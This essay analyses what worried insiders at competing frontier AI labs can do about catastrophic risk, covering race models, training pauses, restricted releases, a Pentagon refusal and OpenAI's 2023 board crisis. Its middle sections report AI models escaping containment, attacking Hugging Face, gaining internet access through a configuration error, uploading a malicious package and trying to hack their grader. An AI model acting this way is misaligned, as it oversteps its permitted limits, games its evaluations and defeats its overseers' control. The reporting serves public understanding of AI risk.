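# What People Who Fear Catastrophe Can Do Inside a Competing Frontier AI Company

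## Why competition limits what a worried insider can do

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Some of the people who lead these companies or work for them believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, yet they keep building it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories explained that their employers keep up the pace because each is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

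Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular executive means what he or she says about the danger. They can still ask what someone who sincerely feared it could do about it from inside the company.

What a worried insider can do depends first on what they control. A chief executive and the few people just below control the money, the computing power and usually the decision to release a model. Computing power may matter most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that a lab's chips can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety research, and a chip doing one job is unavailable for the others. Gan's illustrative lab, at full speed, puts half its computing power into stronger models and 5 percent into safety. Board members, and trustees where a company has them, have little day-to-day say over these decisions, but they can choose or remove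 the people who make them. Safety researchers know what the tests found and how much the tests missed. Every employee controls their own labour, which is worth more to the company when few others could do the same work.

None of these people controls what a rival does, and that is where the trouble starts.

### "If we stop, someone worse leads"

People who fear AI catastrophe but keep building AI tend to defend themselves by arguing that if a careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. Anthropic has made this argument company policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the responsible one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore declines to bind itself alone to the precautions it recommends for the whole industry. Jared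 Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers.

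The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false: rivals will continue whether or not the careful company competes, they will be less careful, and being at the frontier will let the careful company remove more danger than its presence there adds.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the conviction that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. Karpf also notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it describes. Staff at every lab can believe that their rivals are less careful, but they cannot all be right. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".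 Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but nobody in this exchange quantifies that effect or the benefits that might offset it.

An argument can be correct even if it suits the person making it. A better test is to ask how competition affects companies that are all equally careful.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

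A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill level, µ, is high, skill decides the race and skimping on precautions helps a team little. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

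Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, their own included, which Armstrong and colleagues thought close to the real position of AI researchers at the time. A team considers a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. Against this, the team was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, a loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until gain and loss are equal, which happens at

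s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the fraction comes to 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two companies, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so a working AI and a disaster are equally likely. If both companies start at full safety and one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. This raises its expected payoff by about 0.01, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, so the company gains overall. The other company has the same incentive, and each has reason to keep cutting until s reaches 0.5, where the gain from another such cut has shrunk to 0.005 and equals the loss. Both end up worse off. At full safety, each had an even chance of a safe win and an expected payoff of 0.5, but at the equilibrium that payoff is 0.25.

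Neither company in this example is reckless. They have identical preferences and both lose from a disaster. The same formula, still with µ = 1, gives the effect of extra competitors and of milder rivalry:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Safety chosen (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |

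Armstrong and colleagues therefore favoured merging teams and building trust between them. They found one exception, in which extra teams can make the race safer. This can happen when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

A more surprising result is that knowledge increases the danger. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when each of the two companies knows its own capability, or when both know everything. A leader that can see a rival close behind takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

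Armstrong and colleagues did not work through the case of a company that commits to full safety whatever its rival does, but the rules of their model settle it. If the rival keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful company wins one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 percent. This is the outcome that the "someone worse leads" argument predicts. But a rival that knows about the commitment can be more careful and still be likely to win, so its best choice is to raise its safety level to about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to about 12 percent, and even the careful company's expected payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. Once the rival has relaxed, however, the careful company would do better still by breaking its word. So in this model, lone restraint can greatly reduce the risk, but only if rivals believe it will last.

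### Newer models, and one experiment

The 2013 model is crude, with one race, one choice and one winner. Gan's version runs over months and lets safety knowledge build up. In it, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario, and the 75 percent is an input that Gan borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparisons are more useful than the absolute figures. When one lab alone adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Forcing every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only to 54 percent if they keep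 racing. On these assumptions, an insider who wins a bigger safety budget reduces the risk, but by much less than a slower race would.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that more fear would not make competitors wait, because a catastrophe that hits them all alike does not change how moving now compares with waiting for any of them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful answer with a model in which two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other's changes. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. In a middle range, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms in this model care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else,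 restraint would be easier to sustain, which is a modest reason to think that worried people at the top of a company make a difference.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from the 2013 result on information. In their model, secrecy is dangerous because a firm that can hide its progress can build a large lead before its rival can respond. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can use information to match each other's restraint. Their model seems closer to reality, since real labs train one model after another.

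There is little evidence from human participants. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose each round between a Safe move of one step and an Unsafe move of one and a half steps that also paid more. Unsafe moves built up a private risk of a setback, capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the opponent having just made one. Falling behind was also associated with more Unsafe play, though this result weakened in some versions of the statistical analysis. These findings fit a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because it expects its rivals to.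 But the analysis was exploratory, and each player's risk fell only on that player, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when the disaster would be shared.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also push companies to act more responsibly. He calls this the race to the top, by which he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting the market spread it, not building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when one accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

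The race model leaves out recruitment, but it is easy to add. Suppose that a careful company attracts better people, who help it regain a fraction k of the speed it loses for each unit of safety. The equilibrium becomes s = µ/(e × n × (1 − k)). For the two companies in the example, k = 0.2 lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to about 38 percent, and k = 0.5 lowers it to zero. The two races are therefore compatible, as Amodei says, and the disagreement is about how much of the lost speed a careful company regains.

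Competition probably leaves a worried insider a good deal of room for some kinds of caution and almost none for others. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, or methods for getting a model to do what its developers intend. That is plausible for faults a customer can see. In a February review of its own record, Anthropic (2026) counted the spread of safety policies to OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success and said it had put its current safeguards in place at reasonable cost. It also warned that the stronger safeguards it had once planned for later models might be impossible without collective action.

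Imitation has other limits. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely, and the company slowest to improve may be the one that matters. Companies can also copy weaker safety policies. When Anthropic loosened its policy, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

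Speed is the hardest case. A lab that delays a model by six months has nothing extra to show a customer, and an ambitious recruit may prefer a lab that didn't wait. Amodei also admits a tension in the race to the top, which works best for the company in front, even though being in front accelerates everyone. In his essays on pacing, he looks to coordination and law to set the speed of the field. His hiring story may well be right, but it is an anecdote in which he names no practice, company or date, and he has an interest in its being true.

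### What would count as an insider making a difference

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people in a declining organisation have two basic responses: leaving, which he called exit, and trying to change it from within, which he called voice. In a frontier lab, exit withdraws a person's labour, while voice relies on whatever authority or information the person has. A believable threat to leave can give a complaint more weight, but actually leaving ends most of the access that made the complaint worth hearing.

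An insider's efforts can look effective when they were not. A convincing case that an insider changed a lab's behaviour starts with a dated decision that differs from what the company had planned, such as a release delayed after managers had set its date. The company should have given something up, such as revenue, computing time or competitive position, because firms have many reasons to make gestures that require no sacrifice. A document or first-hand account should tie the decision to what the insider did. The change should also have lasted through the next period of pressure, such as a rival's launch or a large funding round. Few episodes meet all four conditions. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His claim addresses only the second condition, and the other three still need evidence. The same standard applies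 to any other company.

Evidence that an insider's action changed what companies did is usually missing, and September 2026 shows why. On 9 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported an interview with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety. Three days later, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei called for a slower pace at 10 a.m., and by 7 p.m. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all backed him. But other events may also have influenced them. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Midterm elections were 51 days off, and members of Congress were pressing for action. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had just postponed its sale.

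Each of these could explain the change of tone, and all would have shifted it in the same direction. Amodei gave two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors, and did not cite Coxon's resignation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) correctly reported that the consensus "came after" the resignation, but that does not establish the cause. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season manoeuvre, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. It was fair to ask for that sacrifice, but even a real slowdown would not have shown who or what caused it. An outsider would need drafts, minutes or testimony from people in the room to learn that. Dates alone can only rule out causes. For example, the 1,386 employees made their statement in July, so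 Coxon's resignation in September cannot have prompted it.

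## What leaders can do alone by delaying, withholding or refusing

A chief executive can decide not to start a training run, or not to release a finished model, without any rival's consent. Directors and investors may object afterwards, but the decision takes effect the same day. Leaders have taken five steps of this kind, and some required much larger sacrifices than others.

Pausing a training run usually sets a company back the most, because it postpones the next model and every product that depends on it. The company can use the chips for other work in the meantime, so the main loss is the delay itself. During the pause, it can repair its security or study its existing models before making a stronger one.

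Delaying a release costs the company sales for a while, but its researchers can keep training the successor, so its technical position hardly suffers. The delay also gives the company more time to study the model before outsiders use it. Restricting a model to selected users brings in some of the revenue and keeps the model away from most people who might misuse it. Neither step limits what the model might do inside the company.

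Putting more chips and researchers into safety allows better tests and closer monitoring, but leaves fewer for making models stronger. A company that turns down a customer loses that customer's revenue, and more if the customer can retaliate. Refusing gives the company some control over what its own product does, but the customer can buy from someone else.

### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In *Our approach to AI safety*, a statement from April 2023, the company wrote that it had spent more than six months in between making the model safer. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the rest of the field. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect, according to the system card (the safety document published with the model), but OpenAI did not wait. It had already released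 ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, in November 2022, halfway through the testing. That release probably did far more to start the commercial race than the months of safety work on GPT-4 did to slow it.

Anthropic had a chance to release a chatbot before OpenAI did. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* of March 2023, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Waiting was a sacrifice, since it left OpenAI with the consumer chatbot market largely to itself. But Anthropic controlled only its own release, so its decision held back public chatbots for a matter of months, until OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

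### Restricted releases in 2026

By 2026 the worry had moved from chatbots to models that can find and exploit software flaws. In April Anthropic announced it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, which Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

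The benefit of such a head start depends on how soon a rival sells something comparable, because defenders have only until then to find and fix the flaws. A head start is easier on the company than a training pause, since it can keep using the model for its own research while outsiders wait. But this internal use is also the method's weakness, because choosing customers carefully doesn't prevent trouble in the company's own tests. Gangwar (2026) recalled in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software.

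### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had a much worse incident in July 2026, while testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned down some safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, which nobody had instructed them to target.

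Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could do catastrophic harm, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. It brought in a security firm, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations.

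The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal one that OpenAI had no plans to release. A chief executive who delayed every product launch would therefore not have prevented the incident. Reducing this risk required interfering with research and training.

Straight after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed the work in stages. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model, and would slow development until it had the safeguards its safety policy required. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks.

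OpenAI made the larger announcement on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave that an outsider can use is for monitoring, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power again as the work it monitored. Monitoring will keep using that computing power, whereas the two-week pause was over by the time anyone outside the company heard of it.

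The hold on Astra lasted five weeks at most. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It also set out stronger safeguards for the release. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was on sale, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. OpenAI had never given a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much the hold delayed the release.

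The second pause followed another failure of containment. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and added two independent barriers between its training systems and the internet. This pause was broader than the August one, which applied to a single kind of training.

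OpenAI also held back a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, during the second pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version persisted longer at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. This is one of the few cases in which a named official and a press report connect a dated decision to what insiders said. The delay also came on the eve of a White House meeting on AI, when the company had other reasons to look careful.

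### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic at first denied that it needed to do the same. In August it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights, the files anyone would need to copy it, and to improve alignment.

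Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted Anthropic's decision. This makes the six-week delay a better example of voluntary restraint than either of OpenAI's pauses, when the company was repairing something that had just failed. The delay still has weeks to run, so its effects are unknown.

The same announcement included a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help improve later ones. This sets research back by less than two weeks, since researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them 50 percent faster, the wait loses them about as much work as they do in one week with the previous model.

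### Refusing the Pentagon

The consequences were much more visible when Anthropic refused a customer. It had sought assurances from the Pentagon that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would accept no restrictions. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way by a deadline, the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work and discourages military contractors from dealing with it.

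Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million. The company could have lost much more than that, because many of its other customers also sell to the Pentagon. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions might cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which accepts use for all lawful purposes but lists limits on domestic mass surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with several more companies, including Google and SpaceX. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but the military still had other suppliers. OpenAI's terms may reflect some of Anthropic's concerns, but they are weak evidence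 that Anthropic's refusal changed OpenAI's behaviour, because Sam Altman had already said he shared those concerns.

Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A company's power to enforce the conditions it sets can therefore count against it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still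 stood in mid-November.

By the standard for an insider making a difference, this is the best-documented case so far. The refusal can be dated, the company gave something up, its chief executive publicly explained the decision at the time, and the company kept refusing through months of pressure. The loss did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in November in the largest public share offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the dispute was about what a customer could do with a model, so Anthropic could refuse without building anything more slowly.

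### How much of a lead a pause uses up

A training pause is different because it can make a company lose its place in the race. How much the pause hurts depends on how far ahead the company was. In his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He was explaining why six weeks is a long time, so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small.

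The table shows what share of its lead a company would use up if it stopped completely for "a few months", taken here as three, while everyone else carried on.

| Length of the stop | Three-month lead over a US rival | Six-month lead over Chinese developers | Twelve-month lead over Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 3 months | 100% | 50% | 25% |

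A company with a three-month lead that pauses for 11 days, as OpenAI did in September, is still about 80 days ahead afterward. If it pauses for three months, it loses its whole lead. A company with a one-month lead would be about 19 days ahead after an 11-day pause and two months behind after a three-month pause. If two companies are level, even an 11-day pause puts the one that stops behind the other.

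Few pauses are complete, though, and rivals sometimes slow down too. A simple formula allows for both:

lead left = L − (f − r) × d

Here L is the initial lead and d is the length of the delay. During the delay, the company gives up a fraction f of its normal progress and its rival gives up a fraction r. With a three-month lead and a three-month delay, a complete stop with no response from the rival leaves a lead of 3 − (1 − 0) × 3 = 0 months. If the company gives up only half of its progress, it keeps a lead of a month and a half. If it stops completely and the rival slows by a third, it keeps a lead of one month. If both slow by the same fraction, the lead does not change, however long the delay lasts.

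The cases in this section differ in their value of f. It was close to 1 for the most capable models during OpenAI's September pause and lower in August, when much of the company's other research continued. For a delayed release it can be near zero, because training continues and the company loses revenue but hardly any research time. Companies that announce a "pause" seldom specify f, and without it the number of days is a poor measure of how much research time they lost.

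Pauses can also partly offset one another when rivals slow down for their own reasons. OpenAI stopped some training for 14 days in the summer and its most capable models for 11 days in September, a total of 25 days. Anthropic has delayed its next model by 42 days. If these had all been complete stops, Anthropic would have lost 17 days to OpenAI, not 42. This is a rough estimate, because none of the delays stopped all work.

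METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much improvement as a twelve-week delay would have a year before. If rivals have sped up equally, the lead in months is the same, but each month represents a larger difference in ability. A company with better models can also use them to do research faster, so an early delay may grow into a larger one. The formula leaves that out, so it probably understates how far a long pause in training would set a company back.

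### Does a lone pause only hand over the lead?

Critics argue that a company that pauses alone puts a less careful company in front and leaves the world no safer. The table supports part of this argument. A company that stopped completely for three months would lose a typical lead over its American rivals, and if those rivals took fewer precautions, a less careful company would then have the most advanced models.

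But the argument is often extended from American rivals to China, where the numbers do not support it. If one American company stops for three months, the others keep whatever advantage they had over Chinese developers. If the company that stopped was six months ahead of those developers, it would still be three months ahead when it resumed. A chief executive who defends speed by pointing to China needs to explain why a pause of a few weeks would matter against a lead of months. The stronger reason to refuse such a pause is a specific American competitor close behind, along with some evidence that this competitor is more reckless.

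The 2026 pauses offer limited evidence of how much a delay hurts a company. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had done real competitive harm, but it gives no figure. They wanted shared standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind. Yet within five weeks of slowing development of Astra, OpenAI had more demand for it than it could serve. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay. Many things affect a single day's trading, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it does show that they did not panic.

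People who favour lone pauses reply that somebody has to go first, because a company that survives a pause shows rivals, investors and legislators that pausing is feasible. They are right about feasibility. Before August 2026 a chief executive could claim that no frontier lab could halt important training runs and stay in business, but that claim no longer holds, at least for halts of a few weeks.

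It is harder to tell whether the example spreads. Anthropic rejected the comparison in August but delayed its own training in November. OpenAI's pause may have made delay more respectable, or Amodei may have grown more worried over the autumn. He presented the delay as the start of following his own proposals for legislation, not as a reply to OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act. OpenAI's pauses were largely forced, and a rival that sees a company stop to fix a leak can conclude that it should avoid leaks without concluding that it should slow down.

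In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a careful company greatly reduces the risk only when its rival believes it will stay careful. OpenAI disclosed the August pause after the fact, and outsiders had little way to check that the runs had stopped. Anthropic at least disclosed its delay while it was under way, and named a month for restarting and a condition for waiting longer.

The more serious limit is how long a company can delay on its own. Eleven days were enough for OpenAI to investigate a fault and build two barriers, and six weeks may be enough for Anthropic to protect its weights better. Amodei's case for slowing down involves a much longer delay. He believes that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies spent it on alignment. A company with a three-month lead that stopped for a year on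 its own would end up nine months behind its American rivals and, at best, level with Chinese developers.

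## Boards, trusts and who can overrule the chief executive

A chief executive who wants to slow down can do it alone, at least for a few weeks. If the chief executive doesn't want to, the directors are the only people in the company with the legal power to insist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company are incorporated in Delaware, where the law has a board hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve mergers and new shares. The board can also make almost any other decision itself, including whether to release a model. Shareholders normally elect the directors but cannot give the managers orders.

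A board's vote to overrule the chief executive has little effect if nobody carries it out. Most directors work part-time and know the company mainly through what its managers tell them, so they need a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. They also need staff who will stay after an unpopular decision, because a lab can do little without its researchers, and money that will keep coming if the chief executive leaves. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had enough votes to remove its chief executive but had almost none of these things.

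### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a business. Its directors had a duty to the charity's mission of making AI benefit humanity, and Microsoft and the other investors had no say in choosing them. Three directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, leaving six: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. That took four votes, one fewer than if the three empty seats had been filled.

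Sutskever testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The resulting document was 52 pages long. He had also discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time".

On Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that it was dismissing him, minutes before the dismissal took effect. In its public statement, the board gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power, got almost no notice. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

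By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors discussed it, agreed in principle to resign, and then let the deadline pass.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, wanted to rehire them. The directors approached Dario Amodei about a deal that could have merged OpenAI with Anthropic, but he refused. The directors then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Nadella responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

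On Monday 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on from the old one. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. In March 2024 the lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

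### What the directors were worried about

The directors' account of the dismissal under oath was narrower than the common description of it as a clash over AI safety. Toner testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Murati complained that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied it, telling the court "I was not trying to deceive the board" and attributing the trouble to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle whose account was true.

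In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and had not told it about ChatGPT before its release. If she is right, the directors could not have overruled him on the launch that started the commercial race, because they did not know it was coming. In November 2023 they were trying to get a chief executive they could supervise, rather than to block a particular model or change a release date.

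### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the directors never made their case. They had a 52-page document but published only one sentence, from which staff could learn almost nothing. An internal memo then said that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, which made it look even stranger. The directors may have kept quiet out of legal caution or to protect the executives who had complained.

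Money is another possible reason staff signed the letter. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Even staff with no particular affection for Altman could lose a great deal. Sutskever's own stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to ABC7 News. He told the court that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, a reason that someone without shares might also have had.

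Microsoft's offer of jobs for everyone made it easier to threaten to resign. A researcher who left alone would have given up colleagues, computing power and perhaps a fortune, but now the whole laboratory could move and carry on. Once most people had signed, anyone who held out risked being left at a company with almost no staff. So not all of the 97 percent who signed had made up their minds about Altman. Toner has said that many also feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

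Another explanation is that the board's judgement was poor and the staff were right to resist it. The outside investigation gives this some support, but the investigators never published a report, so outsiders cannot check how they weighed the evidence.

The dates help to separate these explanations. Poor communication and money had already shaken the board by Saturday, when it discussed giving in. But it was still resisting on Sunday, when it hired Shear, and it surrendered only after Microsoft's offer and the letter that relied on it. The offer also took away the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI close. In a 2025 deposition Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answering that this could be consistent with its mission. A charity that fears AI might prefer closing its laboratory to running it badly, but closing this one would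 have moved the same people to Microsoft, without the charity's supervision.

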